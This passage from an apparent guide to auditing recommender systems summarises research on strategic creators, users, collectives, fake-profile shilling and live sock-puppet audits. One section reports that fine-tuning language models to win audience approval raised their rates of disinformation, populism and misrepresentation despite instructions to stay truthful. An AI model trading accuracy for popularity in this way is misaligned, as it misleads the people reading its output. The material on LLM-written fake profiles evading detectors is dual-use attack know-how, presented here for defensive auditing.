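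Since 71% of the MovieLens users are men, creators who chase the largest audience would probably favor men at any embedding size. But the gap was smaller for the same users when the embeddings had 3 dimensions, so the audit shows that an engineer's choice of embedding size can affect whom creators serve.

For LastFM, Hron and colleagues looked at which existing artists were closest to the new items. The items were more typical of male artists with 50 dimensions than with 3. This could make adapting harder for women, who would have to move further from their existing music. The researchers suggest that this may happen because the data includes more men and training minimises the average error.

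These comparisons include runs in which the test for a local equilibrium was inconclusive. Excluding these runs made little difference for LastFM but removed a noticeable share of the MovieLens runs, so the MovieLens result is somewhat less secure.

### How far to trust the simulated creators

The creators in this game have full control over their embeddings and know every user's taste and every rival's item. Hron and colleagues defend this as a rough approximation for successful YouTubers, who earn money in proportion to their views and have detailed statistics about their audiences. A small number of these YouTubers attract most of the traffic. The approximation is much worse for creators who post only occasionally and have to guess why a clip did well.

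The users are fixed too. They don't change their tastes, get tired of repetition or spend less time on the platform when it gets worse. The company never retrains its recommender on the new content, and it doesn't force variety into the feed. All creators have the same skill and value each additional view equally.

Hron and colleagues caution against treating the results as definitive, and they could not compare them with how creators behave on a private platform. Comparing two rankings is probably more reliable than making a prediction for either, because some errors in the assumptions will affect both similarly. Hron and colleagues also point out that someone could use the same optimiser to game a real algorithm, which is a reason for companies to be careful about publishing their embeddings.

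### Content that costs something to make

In the exposure game, a carefully researched documentary costs no more than a clip of someone shouting. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, replace the fixed length of 1 with a production cost. The direction of an item's embedding p is its genre and the length ‖p‖ is its quality. Each user sees only the item with the highest inner product. A creator's profit is:

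number of users won − ‖p‖^β

The exponent β, which is at least 1, controls how quickly the cost rises. With β = 2, doubling the quality quadruples the cost.

This model has no pure equilibrium, because either of two tied creators could win all the users they share by making a slightly better item. In equilibrium, creators therefore choose quality at random. When two creators compete for one user and β = 2, the average quality of their items is 0.67. With three creators it falls to 0.50, because each wins less often and so puts less into quality. The average quality of the best item also falls, from 0.80 to 0.75, so more competition does not always give users something better.

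The main result concerns when creators specialise. Take two viewers with the tastes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose a creator wants to give each of them an item they score at v. Two separate items cost vᵝ each, or 2vᵝ in total. A single item for both has the embedding (v, v) and length √2 × v, so it costs 2^(β/2) × vᵝ. If β is below 2, the combined item is cheaper. If β is above 2, the separate items are cheaper, and creators specialise. For two equally large groups whose tastes are an angle θ apart, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the threshold is:

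β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

This gives 2 at 90 degrees, as in the example, and 4 at 60 degrees, since one item can more easily please two similar groups.

Above the threshold, the equilibrium for any finite number of creators contains infinitely many genres, rather than one per group, because creators don't know exactly what their rivals will make, and they mix the two tastes in different proportions. Specialisation also reduces competition. With two creators, two viewers whose tastes are at 90 degrees and β = 4, each item costs 0.5 and wins one viewer on average, which leaves a profit of 0.5, compared with zero at β = 2.

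The two models can produce different results for the same audience. For the 60/40 users, the production-cost model with β up to 2 has an equilibrium in which every item points in the direction (0.775, 0.632). The exposure game at τ = 1 gives (0.832, 0.555), which is closer to the majority. Neither result has been compared with real creators, so an auditor who finds a harm in only one model should report that difference rather than choose between the models.

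Jagadeesan and colleagues also analysed MovieLens, using between 2 and 40 dimensions. The estimated threshold generally fell as the number of dimensions rose, making specialisation more likely. One set of estimates used samples of only 20 to 40 users because the calculation was slow. Still, the result is consistent with the finer targeting that Hron and colleagues found with 50 dimensions. When all creators made one genre, it leaned towards whatever was easy to produce. On the video app, if a confident falsehood takes ten minutes to film and a useful how-to clip takes a day, an audit that ignores production time could miss the main reason creators switch to falsehoods.

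### Clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can invest both in quality and in tricks that raise engagement without improving the content. They find that making the tricks require more resources can lower the average quality of what users consume.

For example, a creator might have 20 hours a week and need one hour for each point of quality. The ranking adds up points for quality and clickbait, but viewers leave if a clip has more clickbait than quality. If clickbait takes no time, the creator does best with 20 points of each. If a point of clickbait takes half an hour, the best plan is 13.3 points of each, so quality falls by a third. The creator still uses clickbait because each point takes less time than a point of quality. The creator drops clickbait and returns to 20 points of quality only when a point of clickbait takes longer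 than a point of quality.

If a viewer's benefit is quality minus clickbait, it is zero in the first two cases and 20 in the third. So the fall in quality doesn't leave viewers worse off here, and a small penalty on clickbait doesn't help them. An auditor who tests a penalty on misleading titles should try several sizes and measure both quality and the viewer's overall benefit.

Immorlica and colleagues also show that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations and, once creators have adapted, can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. These results come from a model, so an auditor can't infer from them how often either outcome occurs on a real platform. But they are a good reason to include a random feed and a quality-based one in the simulation. Comparing the company's ranking only with last year's might not reveal that it does worse for viewers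 than a random feed.

### Creators that write

An auditor can't tell from an embedding what a creator would post, but a language model can write the post. A creator simulated this way controls only the words, as a person does. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for US candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates, or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

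GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas. Each persona compared two messages about the same subject, gave its thoughts and chose one. The first training method trained the model on whichever message the majority preferred. The second, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the personas' thoughts about both messages. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

On social media, Qwen trained with text feedback beat its untrained version 57.5% of the time. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a relative increase of 188.6%. In a set of 1,024 posts, that is about 17 posts before training and 49 after. The table gives the rates before and after training with text feedback.

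| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

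Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But some of the changes are tiny, such as Llama's increase in misrepresentation, which amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. Two checks of the pitches Qwen wrote before training gave 0.68% and 0.98%, so the checker wasn't perfectly consistent either. Llama also became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so gaining popularity doesn't always require more falsehoods.

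To test whether real people shared the personas' preferences, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among the personas. This is good evidence that the gains in sales carry over to people, but it doesn't show that the harmful content caused those gains. El and Zou didn't test the campaign or social media results with people.

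The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the personas' biographies with demographic details such as age and income, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but disinformation in campaigns did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. This is another reason to test against more than one kind of simulated viewer.

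The simulation leaves out the recommender, which is its most important omission for a recommender audit. The personas saw both messages and picked one, so the models learned to please readers directly. On the video app, a creator's video must first rank high enough to be shown, and the ranking counts complaints as interest.

### Adapting to a ranking for 20 rounds

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated creators who rewrite web documents so that a language model ranks them higher, as companies now do to appear in chatbots' answers. The documents covered six areas, including retail products, news and debates, with 20 queries per area and 5 to 10 competing documents per query.

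In every round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times in different orders, and the program averaged the ranks. It then compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of headings and density of citations, and picked the five that best predicted success. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to resemble the winners on those five features while keeping the facts. After 20 rounds, the researchers compared each document's similarity to the winning profile with its quality, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5.

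The correlation between a document's resemblance to a winner and its quality fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. The largest drop was for general web pages, from 0.202 to 0.095. Quality changed little. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rose from 3.51 to 3.62 for retail and fell from 3.02 to 2.84 for books. The documents hardly became more similar, and those for retail became slightly less so, although the H in CHASE stands for "homogenization".

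Constant rewriting might have weakened the correlation by itself, so Gao and colleagues ran a control in which the documents moved towards randomly chosen features. The correlation then fell by 0.036 for news, compared with 0.104 in the main experiment, and did not fall for retail or debates. Other creator simulations would benefit from a similar control.

The evidence is still fairly weak, because the correlations were low from the start and fluctuated. For news, the correlation began at 0.164, reached 0.191 in round 15 and ended at 0.060. If the experiment had stopped five rounds earlier, the result for news would have counted as an improvement. The control runs also started from different values. For debates, the correlation before any rewriting was 0.104 in the main experiment and 0.009 in the control, which makes the later changes hard to compare.

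Gao and colleagues call their creators "non-strategic" because the creators don't anticipate what rivals will do. The creators still change their documents to influence the ranking, but they look only one round ahead and all receive the same unusually clear information about what works. The ranking method never changes and isn't personalised. The quality scores depend mostly on one language model, though they agreed moderately well with three people's ratings of 60 documents.

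Gao and colleagues mention a similar platform from 2025, LEMSS, on which language models compete as publishers to rank highest in a search engine. An auditor of the video app could use the same kind of loop, with the app's own ranking in place of Gemini, and show each creator only their own view counts. The auditor should measure the feed after every round so that the result doesn't depend on when the simulation stops.

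The auditor would also have to change the rule about facts. GPT-5.4-mini had instructions not to invent anything, and a check of 3,472 rewrites found fabrication in only 3.4%. The rule kept fabrication from distorting the results, but it also prevented the simulated creators from discovering, as real ones can, whether falsehoods would rank higher. Running the simulation with and without the rule would show how much more exposure the ranking gives to creators who are willing to lie.

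## Simulating users and groups who steer the recommendations

Creators try to influence what a recommender shows other people, while viewers mostly try to influence their own recommendations. An auditor who simulates viewers has to decide how strategic to make them. People had often told researchers that they trained their feeds, but such claims don't always match behaviour, so a team based mainly at MIT built a music player to observe what people did.

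### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people online and kept 657 after removing those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each person listened to songs for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what participants did, so any difference between groups came from what the researchers had told them.

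The researchers told a random half of the participants that the player would recommend new music to them at the end. They told the other half that the purpose of the study was to learn what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no such information.

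People who heard about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, and people who heard about listening time rated 6.4. The group with no information fell in between. The half who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the other half, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. They also listened to each song for less time, as if they were rushing through the songs to give the algorithm more to learn from.

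Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. For example, people who expected recommendations used the other controls more, even though the instructions never mentioned them. But if people were rating songs strategically, to improve their own recommendations, being told that the algorithm learned from likes should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants brought habits from services like Spotify. Some may also have supplied likes to be helpful, because they had heard that the algorithm learned from them.

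In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described strategic behaviour on real platforms. This figure is rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and its results varied a lot between them. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones.

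An auditor's simulated viewer therefore needs a belief, possibly wrong, about how the recommender works. Strategic behavior also complicates the A/B tests that companies run on viewers. If a new ranking gets more likes, viewers may be enjoying it more, or they may be working harder to correct it.

### When pretending pays

A naive viewer responds to each recommendation in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic viewer also considers how the response will affect later recommendations, given how the viewer believes the algorithm works. Like the fake-account operator, the strategic viewer looks for the policy with the highest expected total, but of enjoyment instead of money. If there is only one recommendation, both kinds of viewer behave identically because there are no later recommendations to influence.

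In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) illustrate the difference with a film service that sorts viewers into only three types: horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both. Suppose Leo likes eight of its ten horror films and five of its ten comedies. If he clicks on everything he likes, the service classifies him as liking both genres and shows him equal amounts of each, so he likes 65% of his recommendations. If he ignores the comedies, the service classifies him as a horror fan and shows him only horror films, so he likes 80%. The company earns money when he clicks, so it also benefits when he ignores the comedies.

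Leo's pretence hurts the company when it wants to change its service. Suppose it considers a filter for violent and crude films that would hide Leo's eight favourite horror films and the five comedies he dislikes. His record shows clicks only on films the filter would hide, and none on the comedies that the service occasionally tried on him. The company would therefore predict that he will stop clicking, but he would start clicking on comedies instead. The service would then show him little else, and he would like all five that remained. Cen and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, and that predictions can fail badly even when the new algorithm is very close to the old one. A more detailed model of viewers doesn't necessarily help. It might match Leo's pretence to a type of viewer whose feed suits him less, and he would then switch to a strategy that earns the company fewer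 clicks.

They call an algorithm trustworthy if viewers have no incentive to strategise and still get at least a set level of benefit. An auditor can measure the incentive by giving an honest and a strategic simulated viewer the same tastes and comparing their feeds. For Leo the gap is 15 percentage points. Under the threat model for people who curate their own feeds, it is a problem when their efforts fail. A large gap is also a problem, because anyone who doesn't know the strategy gets a worse feed.

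### When pretending hurts the group

Pretending can also make a whole group worse off. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) describes a recommender that shows each new viewer a mixture of videos for a trial period and then settles on one type. The three types are videos for the majority, videos for a minority, and mainstream videos that nearly everyone enjoys. The recommender chooses minority videos for anyone who watched at least one of them during the trial or watched nothing from the other two types.

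Suppose minority viewers like 90% of the mainstream videos, 90% of the minority videos and none of the majority videos. The trial is so short that an honest minority viewer has about a 19% chance of watching something mainstream but no minority video. The recommender would then show that viewer only majority videos. The model counts later recommendations twice as much as the trial, and on that scale this risk reduces the viewer's enjoyment by 0.35 on average. Skipping all mainstream videos removes the risk and reduces enjoyment by only 0.30, so minority viewers skip videos they would have liked.

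To strengthen the signal, users in the paper's solution also watch minority videos they dislike. This part of the example is less convincing because, under the stated rule, someone who skips everything else gets minority videos anyway, so watching the disliked ones gains nothing.

This pretending makes the minority look more extreme than it is. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, a member of a group that distorts its behaviour would do at least as well if the group's other members were honest. They also point out that an unpersonalised feed of mainstream videos would satisfy each viewer 90% of the time in this example and give nobody a reason to pretend.

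The two results can differ even if the company in both models wants what its users want, because the film service learns about Leo only from Leo, while the second recommender uses each viewer's behaviour to interpret other viewers. One viewer's trick can then mislead the second recommender about everyone who resembles that viewer. An auditor who simulates strategic viewers one at a time would see the benefit of the trick but miss this harm.

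Haupt and colleagues suggest three remedies, each with a drawback. The company could give the minority more weight in its data, but it would misclassify more of the majority. It could promise to ignore what people do with mainstream videos, which lets them watch freely but leaves less evidence about their tastes. Or it could change the mix of videos in the trial, though the most enjoyable videos may reveal little about who is watching. An auditor can run the same simulated viewers under each remedy and compare the results for both groups.

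Their evidence that people behave this way is a survey of 100 TikTok users in the United States. About 60% said they did something to shape their feeds. Twenty-eight said they would watch different things in a private mode that recorded nothing, but ten of them were thinking of videos they didn't want to be associated with, which is more about privacy than recommendations.

### How far ahead a viewer has to plan

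Many people choose sensibly what to open but then watch for longer than they meant to. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models such people as having a rational side that decides whether to start a video and an impulsive side that determines how long they watch. The algorithm is designed to maximize viewing time.

Suppose a viewer watches a tempting video for ten minutes on average, and a more worthwhile one for four. If she opens everything, an algorithm that maximizes viewing time will favor the tempting videos. She has to open fewer than 40% of them before they bring in less viewing time than the worthwhile ones. But she gets some enjoyment from the tempting videos too, so each time she skips one, she gives up some enjoyment now for a better feed later. If she gives up six points of enjoyment in total, and each later video is one point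 better, she needs to watch more than six later videos to come out ahead. Someone who usually closes the app after five would be better off not skipping any.

Shirali calls the shortest planning horizon at which steering is worthwhile the burden of alignment. Viewers who plan less far ahead adapt to the algorithm's objective instead. A small signal that takes effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can shorten the required horizon considerably. This result is purely theoretical, but an auditor can use the same measure. For the person who wants fewer weight-loss videos, the auditor would simulate viewers who plan for one day, three days and a week, and record for which of them steering the feed is worthwhile. Repeating the runs with a more prominent "Not interested" button would show whether the button helps people who plan only a day ahead.

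The auditor should vary the viewers' beliefs in the same way. One simulated viewer might think that likes affect the recommendations most, and another that viewing time does. If only the viewer with the correct belief can get rid of the weight-loss videos, the app has a control that works only for users who know which signal matters, and a clearer explanation might be an easy fix.

### Collectives

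Users who coordinate can affect other people's feeds as well as their own. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. Drivers for the delivery service DoorDash organised under the name #DeclineNow to turn down badly paid orders, so that the algorithm would raise the pay it offered. People have shared screenshots of harmful posts to avoid giving the originals engagement. Players have "review-bombed" games on the Steam store, leaving masses of bad reviews after a controversy. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, list such cases and ask what would happen if a group coordinated its use of the "Not Interested" button.

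They tested their own recommender design, which they had published with another colleague in 2025. It uses these clicks to limit how much unwanted content people see. They describe the study as a pre-deployment audit and refer to the Digital Services Act's requirement to assess manipulation. Three of the five work at the European Commission's research centre, but the paper doesn't represent the Commission's position.

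The recommender works in two stages. One model ranks videos by how relevant they are to the user. Another gives each video a risk score r between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely that user is to flag it as "Not Interested". A filter keeps a video only if 1 − r is at least the threshold λ. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, lowers the highest permitted risk score from 0.8 to 0.4. The recommender fills any gaps in the list with videos the user has already watched and not flagged.

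To set λ, the company uses conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing a setting so that the average harm to new users stays below a limit. The company reserves the records of Q users as a calibration set. The risk of a list is the share of its videos that the user flags, and R̂(λ) is the average risk in the calibration set when the threshold is λ. For a risk limit α, the company picks the lowest λ that satisfies:

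[Q/(Q + 1)] × R̂(λ) + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α

The term 1/(Q + 1) allows for one new user who flags everything. The guarantee holds however good or bad the two models are, as long as new users behave like those in the calibration set and the risk doesn't rise as the filter gets stricter.

### How ten users tighten the filter

Suppose the risk limit is 0.05 and the calibration set has 999 users. The rule allows a measured risk of at most (0.05 − 0.001)/0.999, or about 0.049. If honest users flag 4.5% of what they see, the measured risk is 0.045, and the threshold can stay where it is.

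Now suppose that 1% of the users, about ten people, flag everything:

- Measured risk: 0.99 × 0.045 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0546
- Honest risk that the rule now allows: (0.049 − 0.01)/0.99 = about 0.039

The company has to raise the threshold until honest users would flag only 3.9% of their videos. The limit of 0.05 allows the equivalent of 50 completely flagged lists among 1,000 users. The rule reserves one for the new user and the collective uses ten, which leaves 39 for everyone else.

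De Toni and colleagues prove a general version. If K users in the calibration set form a collective with average risk r_adv, the expected risk for honest users is at most α − [K/(Q + 1)] × r_adv, or zero if that is negative. Here the bound is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. This is slightly too low because their proof divides the honest users' total risk by the number of all users. Dividing by the number of honest users gives about 0.0404, but the difference hardly matters for a collective this small.

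The attack makes the safety guarantee stronger, and honest users see fewer unwanted videos, but the filter also removes videos people would have enjoyed and replaces them with old ones. A company that monitored only how many unwanted videos users see would think its recommender had improved.

### What the collective achieved on Kuaishou data

The audit used KuaiRand, a public dataset from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. De Toni and colleagues know of no other public dataset with real "Not Interested" clicks on recommended videos. They took an existing trained recommender, picked calibration users at random to form a collective, and simulated which videos those users flagged. They then recalculated the threshold and measured the recommendations for honest users in a separate test set. They repeated the experiment ten times.

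A collective has to choose carefully which videos to flag, because a stricter filter also removes videos from its own members' lists. Once the flagged videos are gone, the members' measured risk falls and they lose their influence. In the worst case, the collective knew the company's internal risk scores, which real users can't see, and flagged videos that the system considered safe, because these stay in the lists longest. Other simulated collectives chose videos using information visible in the app, such as a video's number of likes, position or topic, and one flagged videos at random for comparison.

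In the worst case, a collective of 1% of users, about 40 people, reduced nDCG for honest users by 20% while each member flagged no more than 1% of the videos they saw. The paper's formula subtracts one score from the other, so this appears to be a fall of 0.20 on nDCG's scale from 0 to 1, rather than a fifth of the original score. Collectives without the internal scores did much less damage, and they hardly affected the quality of the recommendations at such low rates of flagging.

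They had more effect when each member flagged 10% of videos. The next table shows the losses when a collective of 0.2% of users, about eight people, flagged at that rate. Recall is the share of relevant videos that reach the top 20.

| What the collective knows | Loss of nDCG | Loss of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Internal risk scores | About 10% | About 60% |
| Number of likes | About 2% | About 10% |

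These results are for a company that wants to cut unwanted content by 25%. When a collective of 1% of users knew the risk scores and flagged 10% of videos, up to 80% of recommendations were videos people had already seen.

Such a small group can do this because hardly anyone else uses the button. De Toni and colleagues say the average user flags about 0.002% of videos, though elsewhere they call 0.1% close to what happens in practice. If 1% of users flag 10% of their videos, they produce about as many flags as everyone else combined at the 0.1% rate, and about fifty times as many at the 0.002% rate. A company should therefore measure this rate on its own platform before estimating the danger.

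The collective doesn't have to be malicious, since some people press "Not Interested" because they are tired of seeing the same thing. In this recommender, their clicks could tighten the filter, which would show them more repeats and give them more reason to press the button. De Toni and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't simulate it. It would be a natural next test because it only requires simulating viewers who get bored with repeats.

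### Why the collective couldn't silence a topic

A group might want to hide a particular topic or creator rather than spoil the whole feed. To test whether a group could do this, De Toni and colleagues had one collective flag every video with a certain tag, about 10% of what its members saw. Another collective flagged the same number of videos at random. Honest users were shown videos with the tag about equally often in both cases, whether the collective made up 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of users.

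The reason is that the threshold rule counts flags without recording which videos received them, so the total tightens the filter for every topic. Some topics can still lose more exposure than others. De Toni and colleagues found such a disparity even without a collective, between two groups of videos that users flagged equally often. When the company aimed to halve unwanted content, one group kept its exposure and the other lost nearly 30%, because the risk model scored them differently. A collective could make such a disparity worse by tightening the filter, but it couldn't choose which group loses exposure.

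This result is reassuring, but the experiment recalculated only the threshold and never retrained the risk model. If a company retrained the model on the new flags, it might learn to score videos with the chosen tag as risky, and the filter would then remove them first. An auditor should repeat the suppression test after at least one round of retraining before telling a company that its creators are safe from this tactic.

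### A threshold for each user

De Toni and colleagues suggest calculating a separate threshold for each user from that user's own record. The rule stays the same, but Q becomes the number of that user's calibration records. Members of a collective can then spoil only their own feeds.

They tested this against the worst-case collective, made up of 1% of users. Compared with the shared threshold, individual thresholds raised nDCG by up to 0.3 and recall by up to 0.4, and cut repeated videos by about 99%. Both versions kept unwanted content within the limit. Most people flag so little that the filter had to replace only about 1.5 of the 20 videos in an average list.

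This is a strong result, but some of the improvement may be unrelated to the collective. A shared threshold has to suit both people who flag a lot and people who never do, so individual thresholds might give better recommendations even when nobody is attacking. Testing shared and individual thresholds without a collective would separate the two effects.

The rule is harder to apply to new users. With a limit of 0.05, it requires 1/(Q + 1) to be at most 0.05 even for someone who has never flagged anything, so no threshold can satisfy it for a user with fewer than 19 calibration records. De Toni and colleagues propose starting new users on a preset risk tolerance, or on one borrowed from their friends or from people who behave similarly. Borrowing could let the collective influence recommendations again, because its members could befriend new users or imitate their habits. The auditor should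 include both tactics in the retest.

### Promoting an artist

Collectives can also raise an item's exposure. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), whose work De Toni and colleagues summarise, studied fans who want a music service to recommend a little-known artist. The fans reorder the songs in their own playlists, which the service uses as training data. A collective that controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could make the artist significantly more visible.

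The fans managed to shift recommendations for one chosen artist, but the "Not Interested" collective couldn't do the same for one chosen topic. The main reason is probably how their actions reach other people. The model learns which songs belong together from their positions in playlists, so it still has the information about the artist after training. When the company averages the flags in a calibration set, it discards the information about which video each flag was for. An auditor can therefore learn a lot before running anything by tracing where each signal goes. The simulation has to retrain the model if the signal enters the training data, but if the signal only sets a threshold, recalculating the threshold is enough and takes far less computation.

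Like the diabetes patients described earlier, these fans may have a legitimate aim, so the simulation should also record whether other listeners finish the artist's songs.

According to De Toni and colleagues, research on several groups with different goals suggests that a collective's size affects its success more than how alike its members are. An auditor with limited time should therefore vary the size first. It also makes sense to simulate two opposed collectives, such as fans of rival artists, because a recommender that resists one group might behave unexpectedly when two try to steer it in different directions.

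### Fake profiles

An auditor who can't recruit real fans can simulate them with a shilling test, or profile-injection test. The auditor adds made-up users to a copy of the training data, retrains the recommender and measures how far a chosen item rises or falls. These tests need little more than a table of ratings, so they suit a trained model with public data, which takes the fewest resources of the environments described earlier. De Toni and colleagues distinguish these tests from their own study, in which the collective consisted of real accounts using a button as the company intended.

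The main inputs are the number of fake profiles, the number of items each one rates, and whether the aim is to promote or demote an item. The profiles also have to rate items other than the target, or a recommender that compares users would find nothing in common between them and real people. An auditor should report fake profiles as a share of all users, since fifty of them have much more influence in a dataset of 943 people than in one of a million.

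As with the fake-account operator, the auditor should repeat the test while varying how much the simulated attacker knows. At the lowest level, the attacker knows only what any visitor can see, such as which films are popular. At the next level, they know the average rating of each item. At the highest, they have the model itself. If the attack works only at the highest level, keeping the model secret offers some protection, but perhaps not for long. De Toni and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which researchers extracted a working imitation of a recommender without access to its training data.

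Two metrics are common. The prediction shift is the average change in the item's predicted rating among honest users. The hit ratio is the share of honest users who get the item in their top ten, or in a list of another length. Suppose that fake profiles raise a film's predicted rating from 3.1 to 3.6 out of 5 among 1,000 honest users, but most of them already have many films predicted above 4. The prediction shift of 0.5 looks alarming, but the number who see the film in their top ten might rise only from 20 to 25, which would raise the hit ratio from 2% to 2.5%. The hit ratio is the better measure of exposure. The auditor should also check nDCG, in case the fake profiles make everyone's recommendations worse, and the share of fake profiles that the company's detector catches.

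A control run that adds the same number of fake profiles, but has them ignore the chosen item, shows how much of the change comes from retraining on extra data.

Auditors can use language models to test richer fake profiles. A traditional program fills in ratings according to a formula, whereas a language model can invent a person with consistent tastes and write a review to go with each rating. Language models are also trained on public discussion about which films appeal to the same people, so an attacker with no access to the platform's data may know more than older tests assumed. To measure the effect of the written reviews, the auditor can submit the same ratings with and without them. If adding reviews hardly changes the film's exposure but causes the detector to miss more accounts, the language model has mainly helped the attacker avoid detection. The company should then improve its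 detector before changing the ranking.

An attacker may alter the item instead of inventing users. De Toni and colleagues mention research on music recommenders in which an adversary changes a track's audio so that the system associates it with explicit or illegal content. Recommenders that use titles and descriptions face a similar risk from misleading text. A shilling test that changes only the ratings would miss these attacks.

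### Simulated influence campaigns

A coordinated influence campaign can combine all these tactics, using real supporters, fake accounts and posts written for the campaign. Language-model agents can simulate the participants, but the agents in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, the 2025 simulation described earlier, had no personalised ranking to exploit.

To test a recommender, the auditor has to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of having many accounts. One way is to run the same campaign four times, once for each combination of coordinated or uncoordinated accounts and the app's ranking or a chronological feed. The accounts and the number of posts stay the same. Uncoordinated accounts each choose their own subject and timing, while coordinated accounts share a target and an action. De Toni and colleagues assume only that their collectives share a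 target and an action, because real campaigns often form around a public call without central control.

Suppose that the campaign's candidate gets these shares of exposure:

| | Feed in order of time | App's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **No coordination** | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| **Coordination** | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Coordination adds 0.2 percentage points in the time-ordered feed and 2.5 under the app's ranking. The ranking therefore accounts for 2.3 points, which a change to the ranking could remove. If coordination had added 2.5 points in both feeds, the company would do better to look for the coordinating accounts.

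The auditor can repeat the same four runs with the association of diabetes patients. If a proposed fix cuts the campaign's advantage from 2.5 points to 0.5 but leaves the patients with no exposure, the company can look for a narrower fix, such as limiting the weight given to new accounts.

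## Testing live platforms with controlled accounts

Suppose the video app's engineers have run the fake-account operator on a copy of the ranking, and 40 bought comments get nearly every clip through the trial. They still don't know whether comments from a real seller would still be up when the trial ends, because the copy may leave out the software and staff that detect fake accounts. On the live app, the operator faces the real ranking, defences and viewers. But the auditor can't reset the app between runs or stop the company from changing the ranking halfway through.

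### What an auditor gives up

An outside auditor sees only what the platform shows each account. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, explains that researchers have to infer how such a system works from its responses to controlled behaviour. If the operator's clip fails the trial, the auditor can't easily tell whether the ranking didn't count the bought comments, a filter removed the accounts, or real viewers disliked the clip.

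A live test doesn't give the same result each time. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that two users with identical profiles and viewing histories would still get different recommendations. An auditor therefore needs several accounts of each kind before drawing conclusions from a difference between the kinds.

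One run can also affect the next, because the platform keeps a record of what an account did. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, used each sock puppet only once and ran the tests on machines in the country so that YouTube would treat the traffic as local.

Even collecting the data can change a feed. TikTok plays a video as soon as it loads, and the recommender may count this as watching. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) therefore introduced a way to record recommended videos without playing them. The study trained 25 accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning channels, then checked that each account's recommendations reflected its political leaning. Without this check, a finding of no difference between the two groups could simply mean that the training hadn't worked.

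The version of the product matters too. Earlier TikTok audits mainly used the website, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) developed a method for the mobile app to test controls such as "Not Interested". It cautions that a control can have a detectable effect and still do much less than users expect. Auditors therefore have good reason to set a target in advance, such as the 80% fall in weight-loss videos in the threat model for people curating their own feeds.

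### Bots that watch what people watched

In many early audits of YouTube, bots followed a simple rule, such as always clicking the top recommendation. Several of these audits found ideologically biased recommendations. However, studies that tracked real people's browsing over many months found that their consumption of radical videos did not increase on average.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that neither kind of study could isolate the recommender's effect. Browsing records include the videos people clicked but not the others YouTube offered them. When a bot reaches partisan videos by following recommendations, researchers can't tell how much the recommender contributed unless they know what a similar person would have watched without it. Some bots also watched far more extreme content than any real user does.

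To address this, they used real viewing histories from a US panel of 87,988 people. For each of 125 selected histories, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

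The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the bot that replayed the person's history. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. But the real histories presumably include some videos that people found through YouTube's recommendations, so the replaying bot doesn't represent someone using YouTube without a recommender.

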